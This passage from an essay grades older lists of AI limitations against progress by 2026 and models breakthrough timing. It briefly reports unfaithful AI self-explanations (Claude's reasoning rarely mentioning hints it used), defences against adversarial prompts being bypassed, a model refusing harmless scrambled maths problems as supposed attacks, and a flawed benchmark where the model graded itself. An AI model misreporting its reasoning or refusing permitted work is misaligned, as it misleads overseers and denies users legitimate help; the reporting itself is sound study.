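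The case for calling it a breakthrough is that few people expected rewarding only correct answers to produce checking and backtracking at this scale. Russell also set a low bar for some breakthroughs, since he thought a way to discover actions might come from combining existing ideas. He was right about the gap, and part of it was filled five years after his book. Whether he was also right that this part needed a breakthrough depends on whether a successful combination of existing ideas counts as one.

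The second description fits better, because the new training method applied known ideas at a scale nobody had tried. Russell still gets partial credit, since pretraining larger models had not produced this behaviour by itself. The choice affects his list's score, and his defenders can't count reasoning models as the breakthrough he predicted while dismissing his critics' examples of combined methods as mere engineering.

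Reasoning models have partial control over their own thinking. They can check their work, change approach and spend more effort on harder problems, and they learned to do this mainly from the new training method on top of large-scale pretraining. They are still poor at deciding which of several problems deserves their effort, at least when the budget limits reasoning itself. A lack of suitable training may explain much of this, because R1-Zero's training gave it one problem at a time and did not penalize extra thought. Training like Zhao and colleagues' could close the rest of the gap without a new idea if it works on the leading models and lets them choose the order of problems. A fair test would also give people the same exams, since students often spend too long on early questions and run out of time too.

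## Judging reliability, transparency and physical skill

Most of the items graded so far are tasks that a language model can attempt in text. Grading only those would bias the assessment in favour of AI, because Marcus and Brooks also asked for systems that handle unfamiliar cases, resist trickery, show how they reach an answer, and use their hands.

### Beyond the training data

Marcus thought many of his ten challenges came from the failure that made his 1997 networks, trained on even numbers, answer 14 when given 15. The way networks learn explains this. Training changes each weight in proportion to the signal that passes through it:

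change in weight = −(learning rate) × (error signal) × (input)

The input for the last binary digit was always 0, so the weights from it never changed, and the network learned to output 0 for that digit. Marcus reports in *Deep learning* that adding units or layers didn't help, nor did first training the network on odd numbers in a different context.

Marcus saw the same failure in the Breakout program that could no longer play well when researchers changed the height of the paddle. Admirers of an earlier program had said it realised that it should tunnel through the wall. Marcus thought it misleading to credit such programs with concepts like "wall" or "paddle" if they failed after small changes to the screen.

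Chatbots now return 15 when asked to, and they can copy long strings of random digits absent from their training data. Either pretraining removed Marcus's problem, or it enlarged the set of cases that count as familiar. Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, had already argued that in an open-ended world more data "would only broaden the range of interpolation", meaning that the network would still be filling in cases between training examples. Copying is a familiar task even when the digits are new, since text is full of quotations and repeated names. A critic can describe almost any success as interpolation afterwards, so the claim is testable only if somebody specifies beforehand which cases are unfamiliar.

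Perturbation studies edit familiar problems to test whether a model is reasoning or recalling answers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model that recalls an answer should keep giving it after a small edit that changes the meaning, and may fail on a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. A model that reasons should change its answer after the edit and still solve the paraphrased problem.

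*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on AIME mathematics problems edited in 13 ways that preserve their meaning. Some edits reversed the letters of every word, and others wrote the text into a grid. Each prompt explained how to undo the edit. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two smaller open models. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack.

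Gemini's results were uneven too. On the 2024 problems, it scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the same text ran down and up the columns. A person with pen and paper can decode either. Part of the drop may come from the 32,000-token limit, because answers that reached it counted as wrong. However, these problems were already online, so a model might have recognised some of them without decoding the full text.

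A high score on an edited test can be a bad sign. Earlier systems kept much of their accuracy on language tests even after researchers removed every noun or shuffled the words, which should have made many questions unanswerable. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) repeated such experiments with eight language models and added 368 new questions that none of the models could have seen. They concluded that the models were exploiting shortcuts in the tests rather than remembering the questions.

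Current models partly meet the requirement to handle unfamiliar cases. Pretraining has made many more cases familiar, and the leading models' success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that they can also handle some that are not. But Gemini's trouble with columns shows that a harmless change can still hurt performance. Scaling probably accounts for much of this progress, and training for reasoning probably helped with edits that take many steps to undo.

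### Trickery and invented facts

Marcus's ninth challenge was that networks give correct answers on most of a subject but are easily fooled on the rest. One of his examples was a captioning system that mistook a parking sign covered in stickers for a well-stocked refrigerator.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained the next year how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of about 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the total by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.04.

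This weakness has lasted. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best classifiers are nearly perfect on ordinary images. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported that their most robust classifier got 74% right under a standard attack. They predicted that scaling would slowly raise this to about 90%. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off there, because some attacks change a picture so much that its label no longer fits.

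Chatbots are vulnerable to text written to get around their rules, so resistance to trickery remains an open problem. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the designers had reported almost no successful attacks.

Chatbots also invent facts when nobody is attacking them. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in September 2025 that ordinary pretraining makes this likely. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because it has no pattern from which to work out a date it barely saw. Later training can teach a model to decline, but most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues proposed deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong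 answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects the following score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
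|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly but gave about a third as many wrong answers. Models that get more questions right don't always decline the ones they would get wrong. On a test that the research company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining, so about 41% of all its responses were false. Both tests use hard questions and don't allow a search engine, so errors are probably much rarer in ordinary use. Models released since then may also do better.

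Users can't rely on a model's apparent confidence to spot its errors. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) cites research from 2025 showing that models are often overconfident about the material they get wrong. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) reports that, in one earlier study, small changes in phrasing moved accuracy by anywhere from −42.1% to +35.3%.

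Marcus's tenth challenge arises from this unpredictability. He cited the researcher Léon Bottou's comparison with aircraft engines, which engineers assemble from simpler parts whose performance they can guarantee. Machine learning has no such guarantees, and small error rates add up. If a job has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time independently, the whole job succeeds only 37% of the time. Dependability has been partly achieved, because companies build useful products on these models, often by adding search, automatic tests and human review. These additions catch errors but don't make it possible to predict where the next one will occur.

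### Looking inside

Marcus thought transparency might not matter for a robust, self-contained system but could be crucial to engineers debugging a larger system that contained a neural network. Tsimenidis was more critical and wrote that neural networks failed every proposed definition of interpretability.

Researchers can now explain parts of some answers. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas:

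1. They trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Many of its units, called features, correspond to recognisable ideas such as Texas.
2. They mapped how the features influenced one another. One path led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.
3. They replaced the model's internal activity for Texas with its activity for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

The last step is an experiment, so it is much stronger evidence than the map alone.

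They also found part of a mechanism by which the model invents facts. By default, the model declines to answer questions about people, but features for familiar names switch this off. When the researchers activated such features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess.

The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even then it captured only part of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. The model's own explanations can't supply what the method misses. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, as schools teach. Inside the model, one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. In a separate study that year, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used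 a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

Transparency remains an unsolved problem. These methods partly explain selected answers, but a doctor or a trader would want a complete explanation of any answer they had to act on. The progress came from new research tools rather than from scaling.

### What children see and understand

In 2018 Brooks thought researchers would make faster progress by building in abilities such as colour constancy, which corrects for the lighting. He later acknowledged that image labelling had improved after researchers abandoned explicit methods for shading and colour constancy. Networks label pictures well without built-in colour constancy, though that doesn't show that they see colour as people do. He also wrote that people have come to expect human-level city driving from robotaxis. Many of these cars use laser scanners, radar and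 detailed maps as well as cameras, so they don't show that a network can drive with cameras alone.

Brooks's two-year-old can also tell that an oddly shaped object is meant as a chair, or that a rock would do as a seat. Chatbots that accept images can usually make both judgments. But nearly three-quarters of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found on elementary prompts were on visual tasks, so the goal of perception has been only partly met. Most of the progress came from large-scale training on images and text.

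Language models have matched the social understanding of an eight-year-old only on proxy tests. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did about as well as people on questions about false beliefs, like Brooks's example of a toy that is moved while somebody is out of the room. A year earlier, Tomer Ullman had shown that trivial changes, such as making a container transparent, could make GPT-3.5 answer incorrectly. Brooks wanted people to judge this ability over long acquaintance with a system, and a set of short stories can't replace that.

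### Robot hands

In 2018 Brooks wrote that he could take his car keys out of his pocket without looking, but wouldn't let a robot near that pocket. Warehouse robots could bring shelves to a worker, but the worker had to pick out and pack the items. Robots had made very little progress with floppy materials such as cloth.

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built by the company Physical Intelligence. The team started with a Google model pretrained on images and text, then trained it on recordings of robots and people at work. It predicts 50 motor commands at a time, about a second of movement on most of their robots. Many of the recordings contain mistakes, so the team labelled them for speed, quality and errors. When they run the model, they prompt it for fast,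 top-quality work without mistakes. The labels let the model learn from poor recordings that would otherwise have made it worse at folding laundry.

In the company's own tests, success rates were often above 90% on tasks from the training data and 60% to 80% on new ones. The model succeeded 80% of the time at folding shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although it had no laundry recordings from those arms. Ten expert operators who controlled the same arms remotely, also folding shirts with them for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Matching remote operators is a much lower standard than matching people who use their own hands.

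The robot couldn't do longer new tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, from a single request. Someone had to talk it through the steps, although the team could then use those instructions to train it to work alone. Ai and colleagues also admit that they can't be sure which tasks were new, because similar movements may appear elsewhere in the data, so the question about Marcus's boundary applies to robots too.

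Results on other tests are weaker. *X2Real* (2026) tested four models in simulation, including an earlier one from Physical Intelligence, and all of them did worse in unfamiliar conditions. Their success rates at plugging in a charger or putting a ring on a rod were often near zero, even when they completed part of the task. Scores also depend heavily on the test. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), four models scored 94% to 98% on one simulated benchmark and 36% to 50% on another.

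Robots in commercial use have narrower jobs. In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with force sensors, and said it could pick and stow about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses. Later that year, the company Figure said its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory.

Brooks remained sceptical in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). He argued that learning had worked for speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record what mattered in them. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch, and he thought videos of people's hands leave out too much. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In an experiment he described, a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and about four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips. He expected the first profitable humanoids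 with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, so nobody can fully check that forecast until 2035.

Brooks's own 2018 essay suggests that touch isn't the whole explanation. He observed that a person using a cheap reach grabber, with two plastic fingers that can't feel, was more dexterous than any robot hand. The person still feels some force through the handle, but also has skills that robots lacked. π0.7 folds shirts using only camera images and joint positions. This is consistent with Brooks's argument, because folding cloth needs little force or precision, whereas plugging in a charger needs both. The failures in X2Real also fit his argument, but they don't show that a sense of touch would fix them.

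The goal of matching a six-year-old's dexterity is partly met, since robots can fold clothes, wipe surfaces and slice vegetables in some new settings. This grade relies heavily on one company's tests. Household repair is open because no robot can reliably fix whatever has broken, though a chatbot can often identify the fault from a photograph.

### Why hands lagged behind code

Developers had enough pretraining text to take thousands of years to read aloud, whereas 100 robots working day and night for a year would record only 100 years of movement. Videos of people add much more, but they don't record the forces and motor commands involved.

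Robot trials are also expensive, because somebody usually has to reset the robot's surroundings and judge the result, whereas software can check a mathematics answer in moments. *RoboColosseum* (2026) uses over 100 robots in five countries, with full-time evaluators, and describes reliability in real deployment as "a fundamental challenge". Researchers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to set up. Of the 723 robot tasks that *Position* (2026) took from a shared evaluation project, 427 involved picking up or placing objects on a table.

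*RoboDojo* (2026) gives each model ten attempts at each of 18 real-world tasks. If a robot succeeds nine times out of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. It would take about 300 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the robot succeeds at least 99% of the time. Many physical jobs need at least that level of reliability. A robot that drops one patient in a hundred is unacceptable in care work, where a mistake can't be discarded like a bad paragraph from a chatbot.

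Programming, by contrast, had the advantage that the internet is full of code and software can test new programs automatically. Brooks thought it was the furthest from being solved of his seven hard problems. Current chatbots can readily explain short routines with meaningless variable names, like the one he sent to his colleagues, so they meet the standard set by his own examples. Most of this progress came from pretraining on code and reinforcement learning with automatic tests.

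## Scoring the lists as forecasts

Brooks was right in 2018 that no AI program could read and debug code as people do, but badly wrong to rank that skill as the furthest away of the seven he listed. A single score would hide that difference, so each of the four claims needs its own score: that a gap exists, that it matters, that closing it takes a new idea, and that this will take a long time.

People disagree about what counts as a new idea. AI Impacts treated a method as current if it was already known and involved no "qualitatively new ideas", but admitted that this was imprecise. The tables here use three answers:

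- "No" means that scaling known methods, or adding ordinary engineering around them, was enough.
- "In part" means that progress relied on a new training method or a new combination of known ideas.
- "Unknown" means that the gap is still open or that nobody has established what narrowed it. An open gap might need an idea, or just more time.

### Russell's four items

| Item | Real in 2019? | Grade in late 2026 | New idea needed? | Time taken |
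|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Yes | Partly met | No for grammar and everyday facts, in part for combining known parts in new ways | One year to GPT-3, still incomplete after seven |
| Learning that accumulates | Yes | Partly met, but open for learning in deployment | No for using human concepts, unknown for the rest | Still incomplete after seven years |
| Discovering actions | Yes | Open, though long tasks are partly met | Unknown | Still open after seven years |
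| Managing mental activity | Yes | Partly met | In part | Five years to o1-preview, still incomplete |

Russell was right that the systems of his day had all four gaps. This was the easiest claim to get right, since he only had to describe those systems.

It is harder to judge whether the gaps matter while all four remain at least partly open. One way to check is to look at how far machines have got without each ability. Russell seems to have overrated discovering actions, which he thought was the most important step, at least for ordinary work. Agents now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, using actions they learned from human text. He has a better case on accumulated learning, because an assistant that doesn't improve over months on the job falls short of a human colleague.

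None of the four items fully supports the claim that new ideas were needed. Reasoning models and the work on composition support it in part, and scaling alone accounts for much of the rest. Russell gave no dates for the separate items, but in *Human Compatible* he mentioned a timeline of about eighty years for superintelligent AI, which nobody can score for decades. His statement that success was "quite unlikely" within a few years has held up.

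### Marcus's ten and Brooks's seven

| Marcus's challenge (2018) | Grade | New idea needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a lot of data | Partly met | No for learning from a definition, unknown for training from scratch |
| Transfers poorly | Partly met | Mostly no |
| Can't naturally represent hierarchy | Met for sentences | No |
| Struggles with unstated conclusions | Partly met | Mostly no |
| Opaque | Open | Unknown |
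| Combines badly with existing knowledge | Partly met | Mostly no |
| Doesn't distinguish cause from correlation | Partly met | Unknown |
| Presumes a stable world | Open | Unknown |
| Easily fooled | Open | Unknown |
| Hard to engineer with | Partly met | No, because engineers add checks around the model |

| Brooks's hard thing (2018) | Grade | New idea needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Partly met | Mostly no |
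| Manipulation | Partly met | In part |
| Reading a book | Partly met | Unknown |
| Diagnosing and repairing things | Open | Unknown |
| Relating behaviour to maps | Partly met | Unknown |
| Writing or debugging a program | Met | In part |
| Bonding with humans | Open | Unknown |

Four of these grades are new and rest on less evidence than the others.

Chatbots can state Newton's laws and write a program that applies them, which answers part of Marcus's complaint about existing knowledge. They still sometimes fail to use what they know, as the car wash question showed. His example of an unstable world was Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu from people's searches and then missed the peak of the 2013 season. Chatbots can look up recent news, but there is no good test of whether they notice when an old pattern no longer holds, so that item remains unresolved.

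On maps, Brooks wanted robots that could find their way without GPS, and a planning system that could simulate staff and patients moving around a dialysis ward it had designed. Robotaxis partly do the first by matching sensor readings to detailed maps, but the second remains unproven. On bonding, he described Kismet, a robot head that his student Cynthia Breazeal had finished by 2000. It spoke nonsense syllables and understood no English, but a visitor still held a fairly coherent conversation with it and showed it his watch. People's willingness to bond with a machine therefore can't be the criterion, and there is no accepted test for empathy in a machine.

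Programming, which Brooks ranked last, is the only one of his seven that machines have met. His explanation of the difficulty suggests why. He noticed that much of a program's meaning is in its variable names and comments, which earlier debugging software treated as anonymous symbols. A language model reads them as text. He also pointed out that programmers rely on rules of thumb and experiments because proving what a program will do is often impossible, and models can work the same way.

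Across the three lists, two of the 21 items are met, 13 are partly met and six are open. The lists' success rate as forecasts therefore depends on how the partly met items are counted. It is 19 out of 21 if they count as gaps that lasted until 2026, but only six out of 21 if they count as gaps that have mostly closed.

The 21 items overlap, and so do their authors' sources, so the items aren't independent tests. Three lists are also a small sample, selected because people still discuss them, and hindsight can bias the grade of any vague item.

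### Why most of the lists can't be scored on time

Nine of the ten headings in *Deep learning* include the words "thus far", and none gives a date. "Deep learning thus far is data hungry" was true in January 2018 regardless of how long the problem would last. Readers who think Marcus predicted a long wait have to choose the deadline themselves, and their choice can make him look right or wrong.

Marcus also wrote that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and feared that hype would end in another "AI winter", like the loss of interest and funding in the 1970s. More than eight years later, deep learning is still advancing and no such winter has come. But he hedged his statement about the wall and presented the winter as a risk, so neither forecast was clearly wrong.

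The lack of clear thresholds causes a similar problem. Russell gave no test for real understanding of language, so people who disagree about whether machines have it will also disagree about when the gap closed.

### An MIT degree by 2068

Brooks gives a timeframe for only one claim in his essay. He writes that an AI program would need more than fifty years to fulfil MIT's degree requirements, which means not before 2068.

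In June 2023 a preprint by Sarah Zhang, Iddo Drori and colleagues, since withdrawn, seemed close to refuting him. They collected 4,550 questions from the MIT courses required for degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompts, got a perfect score on a test set that left out questions with images.

Three MIT students looked at the questions and code that the team had released, and found several problems:

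- About 4% of the questions lacked information needed to answer them, so a perfect score should have been impossible.
- Some prompts included worked examples almost identical to the question.
- GPT-4 marked the answers itself, using the official solutions.
- When it marked an answer wrong, the program tried another prompt, so the marking gave away whether to keep trying.

The episode discredits that result but doesn't show that Brooks was right. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, especially at mathematics and programming, and 42 years remain, so his forecast will probably fail for written coursework long before 2068. That prediction doesn't extend to the full degree requirements, which include laboratory work and, as Brooks joked, a swimming test. A proper trial would give a system new problem sets and exams over a whole degree, allow one submission for each, and have the usual teaching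 staff mark the answers without knowing who wrote them.

### Brooks's yearly scorecards

On 1 January 2018 Brooks also published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. Most give a year before which he thought something would not happen. He promised to review them every New Year until 2050, and has done so since.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
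| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Wrong: Waymo offered this by 2024 |
| Chatbots in use that keep long-term context and don't fall into obvious patterns | Not before 2025 | Roughly right |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Disputed |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Not yet due |
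| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Not yet due |

In his January 2024 review, Brooks counted large language models as the next big thing he had predicted. They are important enough to qualify, but they are a form of deep learning, which his prediction as written excluded. This is a good reason to have someone other than the forecaster score the predictions.

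Predictions of the form "not before" also favour pessimists, because they fail only if something arrives early and succeed even if it never arrives. Brooks's prediction that the robot dog won't arrive before 2048 would be correct even if it arrived a century later. His predictions with both an earliest and a latest date are more informative because they can fail if something arrives too early or too late.

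### Marcus's two bets

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Marcus replied with five things that he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
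- convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Marcus would lose the bet if machines managed three of the tasks. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa joined him, and *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) made the offer public. Musk didn't accept, but anyone can score the claim because it has a date and a threshold.

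The forecast is not yet due. Robots are still far from being able to cook in any given kitchen, and AI has partly met the test of reading novels. The proof-checking test looks closest to being met. In September 2025 the company Math, Inc. reported that its agent Gauss had finished a computer-checked proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem in three weeks, though with guidance from mathematicians. The outcome may depend on how strictly one reads words such as "any", "reliably" and "bug-free", since few human programmers could write 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

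Marcus found a taker for a second bet in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. The terms are as follows:

- Four tasks are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing a short biography without invented facts, and learning a new video game within hours.
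- Two need an expert: writing a persuasive legal brief without made-up cases, and writing the 10,000 lines of code.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: books of Pulitzer standard, Oscar-standard screenplays, Nobel-standard discoveries, and converting proofs.
- If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.
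- Judges whom both men accept decide, with broad discretion. A task counts if it is feasible for roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.
- The tasks can't each have a completely separate system, though some tailoring is allowed.

They left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on robot hardware. They also made the proof task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The system now has to convert 20 out of 20 proofs, but the proofs may rely only on material that is already in formal libraries or takes only a little extra reading.

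At these stakes, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 10/11, or about 91%. In January 2025, the combined forecast of 54 people on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, was 17%. The rule for winning explains much of this gap. Even if AI manages every other task, Brundage needs at least one of the books, the screenplays or the discoveries. If the other seven tasks each had a 90% chance of success and these three each had 20%, all independent, he would win only about 27% of the time.

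Forecasts on the same site depend heavily on the choice of tasks and dates. Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's earlier tasks before 2030, so forecasters expected him to lose the first bet, which nobody took, and win the second. Four of the first five tasks are also on the second list, but that list gives AI two years less and adds much harder tasks. Even if he wins the second bet in 2027, the 2022 claim will have to be scored separately two years later.

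The bet has about fifteen months left. Learning new video games is probably the task closest to success, given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Chatbots can already write biographies and legal briefs, but they still invent facts often enough that the judges could disagree about whether they pass. The prize-standard tasks have no numerical threshold, so the judges will have to decide what counts as Pulitzer or Nobel standard.

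### A sample of Cremer's limitations

The 40 limitations in Cremer's full table have no dates either, but they are a broader sample of what experts found missing just before GPT-3. Cremer and Whittlestone briefly defined most of them. Grading every fourth entry in their table, starting with the first, makes it harder to pick items that suit one side.

| Limitation | The missing ability | Grade |
|---|---|---|
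| Causal reasoning | Detect causal relations in data and generalise from them | Partly met |
| Hierarchical decomposition | Break tasks and objects into smaller parts at several levels | Partly met |
| Disentanglement | Recognise the parts of what one observes and recombine them | Met on proxy tests only |
| Grammar | Build and take apart sentences correctly | Met |
| Uncertainty estimation | Represent and consider different types of uncertainty | Partly met |
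| Flexible memory | Store and retrieve knowledge for use in new tasks | Partly met |
| Active learning | Explore and learn in self-directed ways | Partly met |
| Generating valuation functions | Work out at once what is good or bad under newly given rules | Met |

Two of the eight are fully met and none is wholly open. Because the sample is so small, the share of the whole list that is fully met could plausibly be anything from under a tenth to over half.

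In a 2021 online discussion of the list, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that the interviews predated GPT-3 and several other advances, and said that some of the quotations were already out of date. He expected the pessimists to repeat their views more loudly if interviewed again. Cremer answered that her interviewees had been neither loud nor angry. She had wanted readers to engage with the side they disagreed with, and she didn't think a year of progress could settle the matter, because both sides relied partly on views that nobody could yet test.

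Later readers split in the same way. One wrote in 2023 that AI had already overcome most of the barriers, giving grammar as the example. Three years later, that is still an exaggeration for this sample. Another insisted that causal models and long-range planning would never work with deep learning "by itself". Both have now been partly achieved, but the prediction could still be defended because agents also use tools and stored notes.

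The map of which milestones unlock others could in principle be scored too. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) list three key milestones, which are symbol-like representations, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things one can't observe, such as intentions. They write that only trying the method and tracking its predictions can show how accurate it is. So far the results are ambiguous. Grammar and mathematical reasoning have advanced a great deal without anyone building in the symbol-like representations that the map puts before them, though networks may have formed something similar on their own. The map also puts flexible memory before continual learning. Flexible memory has been partly achieved and continual learning remains unsolved, which fits the map but would also fit many other maps.

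### Dreyfus and the longer record

Lists of what machines lack go back further than McCarthy's. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He named four things people do that programs didn't:

- use cues at the edge of their attention;
- tell what is essential from what isn't;
- tolerate ambiguity;
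- recognise something by its likeness to a typical case.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he added that human intelligence depends on having a body, living in a situation and having needs.

Dreyfus was right about the programs of his time, and right that writing down rules would run into trouble with all four. The conclusion he drew from this about the limits of digital computers has held up less well. He listed translating ordinary language and recognising distorted patterns among the activities programs couldn't handle, and computers now do both routinely, using neural networks rather than explicit rules. His critics also enjoyed his 1967 chess loss to the program Mac Hack, two years after he had described how badly computers played.

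In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh compared Dreyfus's criticism with four other cases, including the Dartmouth proposal. They thought Dreyfus had understood the field's difficulties remarkably well for an outsider. The Dartmouth organisers were far too optimistic, although they knew far more about computers than he did. The paper concludes that experts are generally overconfident and poor at judging when AI will arrive.

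Armstrong and Sotala reached a similar conclusion in 2012 from 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions looked much like non-experts'. Dreyfus's record suggests that people can be good at naming what is missing even when they are bad at predicting when, or whether, machines will get it.

### Surveys and trend lines

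Experts who gave dates had mixed results. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. The median forecast for when AI could write a high-school history essay that would get a good grade was 2026, and ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022. The median forecast for when robots could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant was about 2022, but they still can't do that reliably. Brooks also underestimated progress with text, but his caution about robot dexterity has held up much better.

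Experienced forecasters also underestimated progress on text. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, arranged for forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. They expected 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks can overstate what AI can do, so the error may be smaller for real work.

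Extending a measured trend has done better, though it was also too slow. In March 2025 METR estimated that its time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of 60 minutes. The trend therefore implied this a year later:

60 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 197 minutes, or a little over three hours

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. At the old rate, the increase from 60 minutes to 12 hours would have taken 25 months. It took 12, so the trend was off by about a year. The essay forecast from 2016 was off by more than three years, though it looked much further ahead. METR's trend covers mostly software tasks and would not have helped predict when a robot could fold laundry.

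## Using a list of gaps in a forecast today

Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend in how well machines invent new actions or learn on the job, because nobody has a good measure of either. A forecaster who thinks human-level AI requires closing such gaps can still estimate how long it will take to arrive by treating the missing ideas as events that happen at random.

### Four missing ideas in five years

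Suppose human-level AI needs k breakthroughs, which arrive at random at an average rate of r a year. The number that arrive in t years, N, then follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = rt. The chance of getting at least k is

P(N ≥ k) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

Russell's list has four items. If researchers make one breakthrough every five years on average, a made-up rate, then r = 0.2, and m = 1 for the next five years:

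P(N ≥ 4) = 1 − 0.368 × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.02

This 2% assumes that every item needs a new idea. Suppose instead that each item has an independent 50% chance of needing none:

| New ideas needed | Chance that this is the number | Chance of having them within five years | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 100% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 25% | 63.2% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 26.4% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 25% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
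| 4 | 6.25% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 34% |

The chance of success rises from 2% to 34% even though researchers work no faster. If all four ideas were still needed, researchers would have to make breakthroughs almost three times as often to reach 34%. Each extra idea cuts the chance so steeply that nearly two-thirds of the 34% comes from the cases with one idea missing or none.

Other assumptions also make a large difference:

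- If the four gaps share a root, as Marcus thought several of his did, they may all need new ideas or all need none. With a 50% chance of each, the result is 51%.
- If there are two more gaps that nobody has listed, each with the same 50% chance of needing no new idea, the 34% falls to 17%.
- The formula assumes that researchers move on to whatever is still missing. If four separate teams each look for one idea, at a quarter of the total rate, the 2% becomes 0.2% and the 34% becomes 14%.

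All of these figures also ignore the time it takes to scale up known methods or turn an idea into a working system.

Published forecasts differ in a similar way. Epoch AI reviewed five models of when transformative or general AI would arrive, with data up to 2022. Its staff most trusted a model that estimates when developers will have enough computing power. That model's median was 2052, while three models based on broad historical patterns had medians after 2100. Epoch AI thinks the long tails of those three models most likely correspond to futures in which AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

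### The Median Group's count of insights

One of those three models counts breakthroughs directly. The Median Group, a small research organisation, published it in 2018. It works as follows:

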